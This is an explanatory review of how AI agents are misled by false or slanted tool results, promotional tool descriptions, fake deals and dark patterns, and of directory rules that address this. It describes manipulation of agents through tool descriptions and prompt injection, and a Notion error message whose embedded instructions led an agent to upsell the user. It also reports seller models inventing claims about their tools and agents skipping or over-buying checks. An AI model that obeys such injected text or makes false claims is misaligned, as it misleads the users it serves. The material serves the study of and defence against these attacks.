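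None of these studies covered the full range of model sizes on one task, and larger models did not always do better. GPT-OSS-120B adopted slightly more small arithmetic errors than the version with 20 billion parameters (58% against 55%). The advantage of larger models may also depend on what they already know. Agents adopted 24% of the replaced claims about papers published before their training ended, but 55% of those about newer papers. A larger model knows more about famous papers, but it knows no more about the shop owner's machine than a smaller model does. It might still be better at noticing that a scan report contradicts itself.

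### One false return among honest ones

Agents do much better when only one tool result is false. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* started with runs in which agents had correctly answered questions that require several facts. The researchers replaced one tool result that the answer depended on, then let the agent continue with tools that returned accurate results. They altered 3,175 runs across three models, and the agent still reached the right answer in 87.5% of the runs they judged. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of cases and Llama 3.3-70B in 71% to 78%, depending on the conditions.

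In 54.8% of the judged runs, the agent reached the right answer without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. These runs made up about 63% of all recoveries. Agents often noticed missing or obviously irrelevant results, but usually didn't notice false results written in fluent prose.

This suggests that later evidence often corrected the answer without the agent noticing the error. The high recovery rate may also overstate how well agents recover, because the researchers started only from runs that had succeeded. Some agents may have remembered the answer from training, which wouldn't help with a question about one particular machine.

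Persistent falsehoods are much more damaging. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compared agents that received misleading results throughout a task with similar agents that received no feedback from tools. Agents with reliable results did better than this baseline, but those with persistently misleading results could do worse. The falsehood in Yang and colleagues' search test was also persistent, since an agent that searched again found the same wrong answer.

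The studies differ in their models and questions, so the gap between 87.5% recovery and 68.0% adoption is only a rough measure of the value of honest sources. But Bronder found a similar contrast with Claude Opus 5. In a separate run, the model could check the colour code with a tool that was always right. It used this tool in all 144 conversations and gave the correct code every time, including the 96 in which an earlier record was wrong. The prompt invited it to check, so the result doesn't show whether Opus 5 would look for a reliable checker unprompted.

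For the shop owner, then, which source her agent checks next matters more than how suspicious the agent sounds. The agent has a good chance of correcting a false alarm if it runs an independent scanner, but it has to do so before buying the repair, because a correct scan an hour later won't recover the $300. If it instead calls the same operator's diagnostic tool and repair adviser, it may receive the same false alarm three times.

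Silent recovery is also bad for other customers. The owner gets the right answer but doesn't learn that the first scanner raised a false alarm, so she can't complain about it. The operator of a tool directory can't count false alarms that agents correct without mentioning them.

A tool may also become unreliable after an agent has come to rely on it. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) gave agents several groups of tools for the same job and secretly changed which group was reliable. Less capable models often failed to call the reliable group, and some models settled into a fixed routine within a few turns. Frontier models kept calling the reliable group but also called the others. An operator could exploit such routines by running an accurate scanner until agents rely on it, then making it exaggerate the threats it reports.

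### When agents trust a tool too little

An agent that ignored its tools would never accept a false result from them. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how often the tools are wrong and what the agent can do without them.

In Yang and colleagues' comparison of tools and users, the six models answered about 53% of the search questions correctly without search and 94% with correct search results. When the results were false but plausible, the models adopted the wrong answer 75% of the time, so they were right at most 25% of the time. By a rough calculation, search would improve their accuracy as long as fewer than 44% of results were false, and possibly as long as fewer than 60% were.

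The same models could do 86% of the arithmetic problems alone, so the code executor had less to add. By the same reasoning, they would be better off without it once its share of false results passed some point between 14% and 35%. An agent should therefore defer more to a tool that provides information the agent can't get itself, such as a scanner that can read the machine's files, than to one that repeats work the agent can do.

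*When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments on how models revise their answers. Evidence from a tool can help when a model's belief is weak, but it can also replace a belief that was strong and correct. Most of the harm occurs when the model already had better support for its answer than the tool was likely to provide.

Models don't always defer to a tool when they should. Cheng and colleagues asked models to answer questions once from memory and once with a tool, and then to settle any disagreement. When the tool-based answer was right, GPT-4o preferred its memory in 42% of cases, about as often as it preferred the tool when its memory was right. The two errors were about equally common in the other three large models. The paper isn't consistent about what its measure of tool bias covers, so the similar rates may mean less than they seem to.

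It also reports which answer was right when a model's tool-based answer differed from the one it remembered. GPT-4o's two answers disagreed on 14.1% of the questions. The tool-based answer was correct in about half of these cases, the remembered one in a fifth, and neither in the rest. When Qwen2.5-72B's answers disagreed, the remembered one was right more often. Even a tool that works perfectly can return a wrong answer if the model sends it a bad request, so it isn't safe to always trust the tool.

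In mathematics, *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) found that models often got a correct result from a tool but stuck to their own faulty reasoning. This accounted for at least 15% of the errors in all 16 combinations of model and dataset. In an example from *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026), a group of agents rejected a tool's valid plan because some of them mistook their own share of the resources for the whole team's. The group failed to agree on a workable plan, although it had found one without the tool. That is a single case, but an agent that can see only part of a machine might similarly dismiss a scanner's report of an infection in a folder the agent can't open.

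Excessive checking is another form of distrust. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) placed seven models in 324 simulated collaborations with partners that could make mistakes. At each of three stages, the model decided whether to rely on a partner, check its work, help it or use some other safeguard. The instructions gave the odds and the costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at every stage in 96.9% of the scenarios, while the other models did so in 57% to 82%.

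In 32 of the scenarios, checking cost more than it was worth. Claude Sonnet 5 still paid for a check in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. The seven models together bought 108 unnecessary checks, 61 of which couldn't have improved any later decision. Some models also skipped worthwhile checks. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in eight of 42 cases.

In the earlier example of an inflated alarm, a second scan was worth up to $110. An agent that checks out of habit might pay $150 for one, or buy a third scan whose result couldn't change its advice. Companies that sell second opinions would profit from this habit, just as companies that sell repairs profit from agents that believe alarms too easily.

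Better information about a tool might not be enough to prevent such mistakes. When Chu and Huang gave models the exact probabilities implied by the evidence, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones. An agent that knew a scanner's false-alarm rate could likewise calculate the right chance of infection and still buy the wrong thing. The partners in the experiment were simulated and sold nothing, but the decisions have the same structure as choosing whether to trust a scanner or test it.

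The same agent can also trust a tool both too much and too little. In the web study by Guo and colleagues, Llama 3.1-70B had the highest adoption rate and the highest rate of unnecessary searches, at 52.9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rates of both, with 24.8% for unnecessary searches. An agent that searches for things it already knows has more chances to be misled by false pages.

### False returns and slanted ones

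None of these experiments involved a tool whose operator profited from the error. The researchers falsified results by design or at random, or used tools that made unintentional errors. No experiment turned up that varies only what a tool's operator earns, how serious the tool's warnings sound or whether the tool adds an upsell, although one may exist. *Advertising to Agents* is the closest study of tools, but it varies their descriptions and measures which tool a model chooses, not whether the model accepts the result. The experiments on sponsors and interested advisers vary what a speaker earns, but the speakers aren't tools.

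The existing figures could understate the danger from sellers. Agents did worst when wrong answers were plausible, when errors persisted, and when the facts were recent or fast-changing. A seller can create similar conditions by choosing the most believable falsehood, repeating it, and applying it to facts the agent can't know in advance. The override rate has no direct equivalent for a scan of a private machine, because the agent has no correct answer to give up.

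On the other hand, slanted tool output may contain clues that falsified output doesn't. The researchers carefully made false values fit the surrounding text, whereas a sales pitch may include a price, a countdown or a phone number. An agent might recognise these as signs of a commercial motive and discount the report, or it might take them as helpful details. The poor results with real adverts are a reason to doubt that agents would discount it, but adverts address viewers, and an agent may respond differently to a report it has requested.

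The usual measure, the adoption rate, would also miss many slanted tool results. To calculate it, researchers need a specific falsehood to look for in the agent's answer, and a scan report can mislead without containing one, as in the earlier example of the outdated library. The closest case Yang and colleagues tested was a summary that kept its true claims and gained a false one. Agents passed on the false claim 27.3% of the time, but an exaggerated adjective would be harder for a judge to mark.

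An experiment on slant must measure what the agent advises as well as what it repeats. Researchers could give agents the same scan findings, varying only the wording, the repair offer and a plain statement that the operator sells repairs, then ask each agent how likely an infection is and whether the owner should pay. The test would need infected machines as well as sound ones, since otherwise an agent that dismissed every alarm from a seller would get a perfect score. It would also need a known false-alarm rate. Without one, if an agent's estimate dropped from 50% to 30%, researchers could tell that the seller's interest had some effect, but not whether the estimate should have dropped to 7.7%.

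## Agents as customers: tool choice and simulated shops

The shop owner's agent has to choose a scanner before it can judge that scanner's alarms. If ten are available, it will usually choose by reading the descriptions their operators wrote. Researchers have studied this choice by offering agents several tools that do the same job and changing the wording of one tool's description. Other researchers have sent agents into simulated shops, where the sellers' text appears on product pages and in offers.

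### How far wording shifts the choice of tool

In *MPMA*, a paper at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Wang, Zhang and colleagues gave agents six MCP servers with the same function, five with plain descriptions and one with a promotional description. They repeated this for eight kinds of server, such as weather and web search, with ten user requests for each. When the promotional description opened with a crude boast, all five models tested picked that server every time in almost every setting.

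A user or reviewer could easily spot a crude boast, so Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o write subtler promotion in four advertising styles and revise it over several rounds to make it look less suspicious. If the wording had no effect, the sixth server would have received about 17% of the requests.

| Model choosing the server | Average share of requests that went to the subtly promoted server |
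|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79% |
| Qwen3-235B | 74% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 22% |

Text that read like expert advice or a user's recommendation worked best, averaging 82% across the five models. Five language models acting as reviewers flagged 37.5% of the crude boasts and 10% of the plain originals as suspicious, but none of the revised adverts in this style. Each figure rests on only 40 judgements, and one of the reviewers was GPT-4o, which had picked the least suspicious versions. Some directories ban promotional descriptions, but a reviewer who looks only for suspicious wording could miss adverts like these.

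The 17% baseline is one sixth, which assumes that agents have no other reason to prefer one server, but they often have one. In *Advertising to Agents*, two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, each picked the first of two identical listings about 86% of the time. In an earlier, exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time. The true baseline for a server may therefore be well above or below 17%, depending on its place in the list.

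*Advertising to Agents* ran every comparison in both orders to control for order effects. Four kinds of praise together still raised a tool's share of the choices by about 43 percentage points. Superlatives were the most effective single kind. An operator could gain about as much by adding one superlative as by measuring and publishing a checkable fact, such as the resolution of a weather forecast.

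A plain label made models more careful. In the exploratory test, marking the promoted tool as "Sponsored" lowered its share by 26 to 34 percentage points in four of five models, but by only 3 in DeepSeek-V3. Pradhan and Goley found that hints of a conflict of interest had almost no effect, perhaps because they were much harder to notice. But Pouryousef and colleagues found labels on fewer than a tenth of the adverts in tool returns.

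Other experiments found shifts of a similar size. *ToolTweak* (2025) repeatedly edited a tool's name and description, and raised its selection rate from about 20% to as much as 81%. Edits that worked on one model tended to work on others. According to *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025), claiming that a tool is actively maintained or adding examples of its use can also make agents call it more often. The paper attributes this to the protocols, which have no way to ensure that a tool's description matches what it does. The agent's explanation may not reveal the influence, since *BiasBusters* (2025) found in a preliminary check that models often don't say why they chose a particular tool.

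### What the wrong choice costs

A selection rate near 100% can come from a very weak preference. If six weather tools return the same forecast, the agent loses nothing by choosing the one with the boastful description, so even a slight preference can decide every choice. To judge the harm, researchers have to make the promoted option worse and see whether agents still choose it.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures the effect of marketing cues in money. It raises the price of a promoted product until agents choose it only half the time. For example, if agents were equally likely to buy a $46 kettle with a "best seller" badge and the same kettle without one for $40, the badge would be worth $6 to the seller, at the buyer's expense. Across 113,472 trials with seven models, this measure revealed differences between cues that had seemed equally effective when prices were equal. Most cues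 had little effect on one model, Jev, but the strongest claims about a product's popularity did change its choices.

*Advertising to Agents* tested praise for a tool that couldn't do the job. The two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, never chose the tool when it covered the wrong region or language, with or without praise. They did much worse when the tool's numerical limit was too low for the job. In that case, praise raised the share of trials in which GPT-5.4-nano chose the tool from 16% to 51%, and the share for GPT-5.4-mini from 0% to 21%.

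The hardest case was a request to handle a 300 MB file, with one tool limited to 5 MB and the other to 2 GB. Nano chose the 5 MB tool half the time even without praise, and 80% of the time with it. When an email had to reach 120 recipients and the praised tool allowed three, nano chose that tool only 20% of the time. The file task required comparing megabytes with gigabytes, which may explain part of the difference, but six tasks are too few to be sure. Both models are small, and a stronger one might make fewer such mistakes.

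A bad choice of scanner exposes the shop owner to a higher risk of false alarms. Suppose an honest scanner competes with one that turns 60% of its clean results into alarms. If her agent picked each half the time, about a third of machines with nothing wrong would get a false alarm. If praise raised the inflating scanner's share by 43 points, to 93%, then 58% of those machines would. Praise in a scanner's description can therefore harm her even if the agent judges every scan report perfectly.

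### From a question to a paid call

In the tests so far, researchers chose which tool or product to promote. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) instead gave every tool a language model that could rewrite its description, then measured how often buyers still got what they needed. They took ten data tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram from the Apify store, which charges for each use of a tool. Before opening the market, they ran every tool on 30 products or accounts and recorded which of 12 facts it returned. This gave them 360 questions for each platform and a record of which tools could answer each one.

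Suppose a user wants to know the bestseller rank of an Amazon product. Before the question arrives, each tool's *seller agent* has had a chance to rewrite the tool's description. The agent has seen the original description, the inputs the tool accepts, one real result from the tool, every rival's current description and how often buyers chose each tool in the last round. Its instruction is a single sentence that sets the objective of being selected more often, with no mention of honesty or exaggeration.

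The buyer agent then receives the question and a list of the ten tools in random order, under code names. Each tool has a description of up to 300 characters, which is where the seller's text appears. The buyer is told that all the tools cost the same, but not who made them or how many others use them, so it has to choose based on the descriptions alone. It calls one tool, which would cost money in the real store. The researchers then end the session and look up whether that tool returns the bestseller rank.

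The buyers were two current products, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. Five models took turns running all the sellers. The table shows results for the worst of the five, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| How the buyer chose a tool | Amazon questions answered | Instagram questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 28% | 35% |
| From the vendors' original descriptions | 89% | 77% |
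| After Gemini 3.8 Flash had rewritten the descriptions | about 30% | 40% |
| With perfect knowledge of the tools | 98% | 94% |

On Amazon, the buyers' answers fell from about 320 to about 110. By the end, each description written by Gemini 3.8 Flash contained an average of 4.7 claims that were missing from the result its seller agent had been shown. The sellers also copied the wording of popular rivals until the descriptions were too similar to tell the tools apart, and buyers began to choose by position in the list. Buyers chose tools that could answer almost nothing between a quarter and two fifths of the time. Those tools made up two fifths of the list, so the buyers were doing little better than guessing.

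The other four seller models did much less harm. Their descriptions also came to advertise facts that the tools usually failed to return, but averaged at most 0.8 claims that the sellers' own evidence contradicted. Buyers kept choosing capable tools and answered about as many questions as before. However, the most capable tool's share of the choices fell by at least ten percentage points in seven of the ten combinations of seller model and platform.

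Nobody in this market asked for a false description. A vendor that told Gemini 3.8 Flash to win more customers could have misled buyers without knowing it. Seller models differed so much that the choice of model may affect a listing's accuracy more than the vendor's intentions do.

Wang and colleagues found a more encouraging result in a market of eight time servers, where six promoted themselves and two kept plain descriptions. DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose a plain one every time, and their stated reason was that they preferred the most straightforward tool. GPT-4o and Qwen3 still chose a promoted one. This was a small test with one kind of server, but it fits the other results. An agent can avoid boasts if a plain alternative remains. In *Toolflation*, however, the false claims were lists of facts that read like plain descriptions, and every seller was free to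 add them.

Ending the session after one call may overstate how lasting the damage is for data tools. An agent that asks for a bestseller rank and doesn't get one can see that the call failed and try another tool. Even if it picked three different Amazon tools at random, it would have a 53% chance of including at least one of the two best, which answer 92% and 83% of the questions. A malware scanner's false alarm doesn't look like a failure, so an agent that chose the wrong scanner would have no such reason to try another.

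### First offers and fake deals

In a simulated shop, an agent may have to judge prices and offers as well as descriptions. In 2025, Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace experiment put 100 buyer agents and 300 seller agents in a market with play money. According to Sumsub (2025), the buyers consistently took the first offer that seemed good enough. ArnoldIT's *Smart Shopping* (2025) quotes a report that this made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as better quality.

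Microsoft also tried six ways to manipulate the buyers, from fake credentials to prompt injection. GPT-4o and the open model GPT-OSS-20b sent all their payments to the malicious sellers, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted. The harshest methods were attacks a criminal would use, so the results are weaker evidence about ordinary sales talk. But Qwen3-4b was swayed by simple appeals to authority, which an honest-looking business could easily make.

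A model that resists sellers in one test may not resist them in another. GPT-4o was the model least affected by the subtle adverts in *MPMA*, sending the promoted server only 22% of its requests, but it was among the worst in Microsoft's market. A directory or employer that wanted a model resistant to sellers would have to test it on the kind of selling it was likely to meet.

Newer models still make bad purchases. In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, Manic (2026) sent nine models on 6,156 Christmas shopping trips. They bought what Manic calls an obviously fake deal on 37% of the trips. Claude Opus was the only model that never bought it. If each model made the same number of trips, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time on average.

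That average could hide large differences among the eight. We would also need to know whether Claude Opus accepts genuine bargains, because a model that avoided every discount would never buy a fake one. Even so, a 37% failure rate with an obvious fake is a poor sign for subtler offers. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) warned before Black Friday that AI assistants were accidentally steering real shoppers to online shops created by scammers.

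Agents also differ in which ordinary products they choose. For *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify’s Catalog*, published earlier in November, Manic had three Claude models choose from the same 20 products 1,980 times, and no two had the same top choice. Such differences among one company's models make it harder for a seller to write a page that appeals to every agent. A user who switches to another version of the same assistant may also get a different recommendation for reasons unrelated to her needs.

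Many of these experiments simplify shopping in ways that favour quick choices. Some show the agent a single page of products, without full reviews or a chance to go back and forth, and only ask it to state what it would buy. Tests of tool choice often require the agent to call exactly one tool. In practice, the shop owner's agent could decline to buy, ask her a question or run two free scanners.

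### Dark patterns

A *dark pattern* is a design that steers people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked insurance box or a cancel button hidden behind several screens. Like a slanted tool return, it can work without any false statements.

Agents appear more vulnerable to dark patterns than people are. When researchers gave leading agents 700 web tasks containing such designs, 100 of them real-world tasks, the designs steered the agents to the harmful outcome more than 70% of the time, compared with an average of 31% for people. Larger models and models that reasoned for longer were more susceptible. The fake-deal test might suggest the opposite, since Claude Opus is a large model. One possible explanation is that spotting a fake deal requires knowing what things should cost, which larger models know more about, while many dark patterns exploit a tendency to follow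 a page's instructions to the end.

Tools give sellers similar opportunities. An operator decides which inputs its tool accepts and what happens if the agent leaves one out. Suppose a tool for booking a $300 repair has an optional input for annual protection, set to "yes" by default. An agent that fills in only the required inputs would buy a subscription the shop owner never asked for. This could happen even if the tool's description were accurate and disclosed the default.

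### Would shops let agents compare prices?

In *Agents vs ecommerce*, the writer Cory Doctorow (2026) argues that shops are the main obstacle to shopping agents. The original promise, as he describes it, was a chatbot that would find every flight meeting the user's criteria, compare the prices and book the best one. He points out that many large sellers make money by preventing this comparison. They add fees late in the purchase (drip pricing) or use data about each customer to set an individual price. He writes that such shops "don't want to be legible to automated tools".

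He compares the plan with the Semantic Web, an earlier project to label online information so that programs could understand it. In 2001 he criticised that project for needing everyone to put its priorities ahead of their own. He thinks shopping agents likewise need cooperation from companies that would lose money by cooperating. He cites reports that shopping sites have begun blocking agents in large numbers. He acknowledges that the sites have some legitimate reasons. For example, an agent can keep renewing a temporary hold on a used item so that nobody else can buy it.

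This is only an argument that sellers will hide from agents, but the same motive could also lead them to mislead agents. A shop that profits from fees added late in a purchase can block an agent, or it can keep the sale by letting the agent in and showing it a low first price. The second option would be especially attractive if agents took the first good offer, as they did in Microsoft's market.

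One argument for using agents as customers is that they are patient. Drip pricing, which adds fees during checkout, works partly because a person who has spent ten minutes on a booking is reluctant to start again elsewhere. An agent could fill a basket at ten shops, go to the last page before payment and compare the full totals. It could also read the small print on every offer, which few people do. If enough customers used such agents, shops would gain less from hiding fees and more from lowering prices.

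This doesn't require every shop to cooperate. A shop with low total prices benefits from showing them to agents. The other shops are then under pressure to show theirs, because agents can assume that a shop hiding its total is expensive. This is Milgrom's argument about withheld information, and it works better for prices than for most claims because an agent can check the total at the checkout.

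But comparison helps only if there is a cheaper offer. Doctorow also mentions "most favored nation" deals, in which a seller promises a platform that it won't offer better terms elsewhere. If such deals keep the price of a product the same in ten shops, an agent gains nothing by visiting all ten. And a shop with enough loyal customers may accept losing the customers who send agents.

Experiments give the optimistic view only partial support, because agents often compare less than they could. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University tested eight models in a simulated shop. The models were less likely to find the lowest unit price when the instruction was vague and looking at product details had an artificial cost. A shop can similarly make comparison harder by spreading its prices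 over several pages. The user can help by asking for the lowest price per unit, including all fees, instead of "a good deal".

Comparing more offers also doesn't help if the offers are uninformative. In *Toolflation*, buyers could read all ten descriptions at once. This was enough to find a capable tool under four of the five seller models, but it hardly helped under the fifth. This result supports the worry about sellers, though most of the seller models tested left the market usable.

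Doctorow's other objection is that splitting a purchase among several specialised programs multiplies their errors. If four steps each succeed 95% of the time and the purchase needs all of them, it succeeds only 81% of the time. This assumes that no step catches another's mistakes, so a program that checked the final basket against the user's request could improve the odds.

Roberts (2026) reports in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* that shopping agents failed nearly half the time in a Visa test of tasks such as buying a television. Agents running on Gemini and Muse scored highest. The failure rate alone can't settle the argument about sellers. Misreading an honest page is the agent's fault, and better models may fix it. But if the shop blocks the agent or hides the price, better models may only lead the shop to try harder.

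### Reputation, refunds and real goods

Tang and colleagues removed prices, vendor names and usage counts from their market so that they could attribute any change in the buyers' choices to the descriptions. This also removed most of the penalties a bad seller would face. In a real store, if a tool was advertised as returning 12 facts but returned none, it would draw complaints, and agents that kept records could avoid it.

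Payment disputes would also put pressure on a seller of fake deals. If one in ten of its customers disputed the charge, its dispute rate would be ten times the 1% limit that threatened Paddle's accounts. A simulation that leaves out disputes may exaggerate how long such a seller could last. But the seller could come back under a new name, as PC Vark did with its extra accounts.

Adding a reputation system to a simulated market wouldn't necessarily protect buyers. Sumsub lists fake reviews among the tactics that worked on agents in Microsoft's market, and claims of popularity swayed models both in tool descriptions and as product cues. A seller that can invent customers could use a rating system as advertising. To learn whether reputation helps, researchers would need to compare a market where ratings come only from completed purchases with one where sellers can also buy ratings.

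Returns are harder to simulate because nobody has settled who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing. One person interviewed by Fortune (2026) says that liability is "wide open right now" and that companies are negotiating it among themselves. Another interviewee, Maher, expects customers to blame the shop regardless of its terms and conditions. If his agent bought an unwanted blazer from Gap, he would probably complain to Gap and expect a refund. A shop that had to refund many such purchases would have less reason to trick agents into making them.

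Anthropic's *Project Deal* replaced play money with real goods. Claude agents haggled on behalf of Anthropic employees, each with $100 to spend, and struck 186 deals totaling just over $4,000. The employees then handed over the items, which included a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. Most of the items were cheap, and a seller who misdescribed one would have had to face the buyer at work. Participants were enthusiastic and said they would pay for a similar service.

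In a parallel experiment that it kept secret from the participants, Anthropic varied which model represented each person. Claude Opus 4.5 got better prices and closed more deals on average than the smaller Claude Haiku, according to a report by The Decoder that Parekh quotes in *AI*. The losers didn't notice, according to the report's headline. Refunds and bad reviews depend on customers noticing. Someone whose agent buys a fake deal will probably find out when the parcel arrives, but the shop owner whose agent buys an unnecessary $300 repair gets a working machine and has nothing to send back.

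## Directory rules, developers' guidance and tested remedies

An owner who never finds out that a repair was unnecessary won't ask for a refund, so any protection has to work before she pays. Companies that run tool directories can refuse to list a tool. Model developers can tell their models how to treat what tools return, and whoever sets up an agent can add their own instructions.

### What the directories forbid

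Anthropic's Software Directory Policy bans software that serves "advertisements, sponsored content, paid product placements" or exists mainly to promote something. A tool's description must match what the tool does, and a tool may not push Claude into calling other software the user didn't ask for. The policy also bans tools that carry out financial transactions for users. Anthropic can grant written exceptions to the bans on adverts and transactions.

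OpenAI's guidelines cover in more detail how operators earn money. Under the heading "fair play", they bar plugins (OpenAI's term for the entries in its directory) from having descriptions or other "model-readable fields" that manipulate how the model selects or uses other plugins. Plugins also can't serve adverts, sell digital products or services, or promote upgrades. If a feature needs a more expensive plan, the plugin may say so and link to a page describing the plans, but not to a checkout or a page that starts the upgrade.

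Under these rules, neither directory would accept a scanner that let the shop owner's agent buy the $300 repair on the spot, unless Anthropic made an exception. But she could read the alarm and then buy the repair on the operator's website, so the operator still has a reason to exaggerate its alarms.

Anthropic and OpenAI both review tools before listing them, but a review can easily miss exaggerated warnings. Anthropic requires every tool to return a successful response when called with valid inputs, and a tool that returns a false alarm still meets that requirement. The operator also supplies the test account, so it could recognise the reviewer and make the tool behave well during the review. OpenAI asks for a "fully featured" demo account, which may never reach the limits that trigger a sales pitch.

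An operator can also change a tool after approval. In May 2026, Anthropic instructed operators in its documentation to put changes straight onto their servers, with no resubmission and "no scheduled re-review". Anthropic promises ongoing reviews in its directory policy, but warns in its listing for *Website Auditor*, a third-party tool, that it can't verify that tools will work as intended "or that they won't change". OpenAI can remove a plugin that it later finds in violation, but its guidelines set no schedule for checking.

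None of this applies to tools outside the directories. A Claude user can add any server as a "custom connector", which Anthropic doesn't review. The server's operator can put a link on its website that opens Claude's form with the server's name and address already filled in, so the user only has to confirm.

### A sales pitch in an error message

yahhi (2026), in *Ads in MCP Tool Results*, describes a recent test of these rules. In November 2026, a user's agent reached the hourly limit on a database tool run by Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents. The agent got the data another way and finished the task, then ended its answer with a "Try it free" link to a paid Notion plan. The user thought Claude was running a promotion until the agent explained, when asked, that it was following Notion's error message.

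The message told the agent to mention the offer in its final response, even if it had found another way to do the job, and labelled the pitch a required disclosure. Botmonster Tech's *Notion's MCP server tells your AI agent to upsell you* (2026) adds that the tool's specification had already told the agent to "follow the guidance in the result". The same pitch appeared when the user ran Google's Gemini, and its link recorded which agent had passed it on.

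Botmonster Tech argues that this breaks Anthropic's policy twice, as an advert and as a set of outside instructions. The first charge is stronger, since a tracked link to a free trial is an advert in the ordinary sense. But the policy doesn't define the word and also requires error messages to be helpful. As yahhi says, a server can fairly tell users that they have hit a limit and can pay to lift it. The second charge relies on a rule against directing Claude to pull instructions "from external sources", and Notion could reply that its own server isn't external. Notion had made no public statement by 28 November, according to Botmonster Tech.

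Such a case would be easier to settle under OpenAI's guidelines, which let a tool explain a limit but not sell a way around it. Notion could name the plan that allows more queries, but it couldn't offer a link to start a trial.

The message also changed over time. Logs and notes that yahhi found in public code repositories show a short error in July, an error with a "learn more" link in September and the full pitch by 11 November. A reviewer in July would have found nothing to object to. Even in November, a reviewer would have seen the pitch only after using up the hourly allowance.

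A similar complaint from May 2026 is less well documented. A Reddit user reported that Consensus, a search engine for research papers, had told Claude to advertise its paid plan after each query. Consensus has a plausible motive, since it offers a free tier and charges for heavier use, according to Scripps AI Enablement's *Consensus Plugin*. The listing text in PromptArmor's *Consensus Connector Risk* contains no such instruction, but it could have been in the tool's description or the results it returned.

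If the user was right, both directories have rules that apply. Anthropic rejects software that serves adverts and tool descriptions that promote products, and OpenAI forbids plugins from promoting upgrades. A pitch after every query would also be easier for reviewers to catch than Notion's, unless their test account already had the paid plan.

### Do the rules cover an inflated alarm?

Notion added an advert to an otherwise accurate error message, and the Consensus user complained of an advert after search results. An inflated alarm is different because the finding itself is the sales pitch. A company whose scanner reports invented infections needs no advert, and "Checks a machine for malware" still describes the scanner accurately. OpenAI's fair-play rule doesn't apply either, because it concerns how the model treats *other* plugins.

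The closest rule is in OpenAI's guidelines: "Results should be accurate and relevant to user input." Reporting an invented infection clearly breaks this rule. But the guidelines set no limit on how often a tool may be wrong, and a list of 552 true but trivial issues might pass. Anthropic's policy has no equivalent rule. It requires all software to follow the company's general Usage Policy, which presumably covers outright fraud, but it would be hard to accuse an operator of fraud for merely making its scanner too sensitive.

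Tools with this kind of business are already in the directory. Website Auditor has functions for running an audit, getting recommendations and checking the user's upgrade status. Nothing suggests that it exaggerates website problems, but a tool that did could have the same list of functions. A reviewer would have to run the audit on websites known to be sound to tell the difference.

### What developers tell their models

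Directory rules would matter less if models were suitably suspicious of tool outputs. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, tells the model to treat instructions in tool outputs, documents and search results as information, not commands. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, likewise gives tool outputs no authority by default. Under either document, an agent that reads Notion's message should decide for itself whether the user needs to hear about the trial.

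This guidance is useful against prompt injection but does little about an inflated alarm, because "this machine is infected" isn't an instruction. The constitution also covers belief, suggesting that Claude can reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and should be more sceptical of low-quality websites. That works for a calculator or a compiler, whose makers gain nothing from a wrong answer, but less well for scanners, since PC Health Check was also well established after years of use in a national chain's shops.

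Agents may also fail to follow written guidance. Botmonster Tech notes that users often share examples of Claude spotting hidden instructions on web pages, and suggests that Notion's pitch got through because agents trust text more when its source looks official. That is a guess based on one case. The agent may instead have judged that the user would want to know about the limit and the offer, in which case its mistake was not saying that Notion had asked it to mention them.

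In the forum post *Preventing Incentive Leakage in ChatGPT App Integrations*, an app builder asked whether an app could declare its incentives so that they were "explicitly excluded from assistant reasoning". A reply recommended keeping descriptions and outputs free of promotion, showing the criteria behind any ranking, and requiring the user's confirmation before an irreversible action. Declaring incentives is a good idea, but the assistant should take them into account, because it can't discount an alarm for a motive it doesn't know about. The coin-jar experiment suggests, though, that a seller who has declared an interest may exaggerate more.

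### Telling an agent to check

Anyone who sets up an agent can add a sentence to its instructions. Yang and colleagues tested three such additions on six models, using the falsified tool returns from their main experiment. In "Compare", they told the model to compare a tool's return with its existing knowledge and with the task. In "Verify", they told it to run one different check for independent evidence if the return conflicted with either. In "Disclose", they told it to describe any conflicting evidence in its answer and explain which claim it had used.

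| Added instruction | Adoption, search | Adoption, summaries | Adoption, calculations | Accuracy with correct search results | Accuracy with correct summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% | 94.2% | 68.1% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% | 90.9% | 63.7% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% | 94.2% | 69.9% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% | 93.3% | 66.4% |

Yang and colleagues recommend the "verify" instruction because it reduced adoption for all three tools without making the models less accurate when the tools were right. "Compare" reduced adoption further in search and summaries but made the models somewhat less accurate with those two tools. When calculations were correct, accuracy stayed close to 100% under every instruction.

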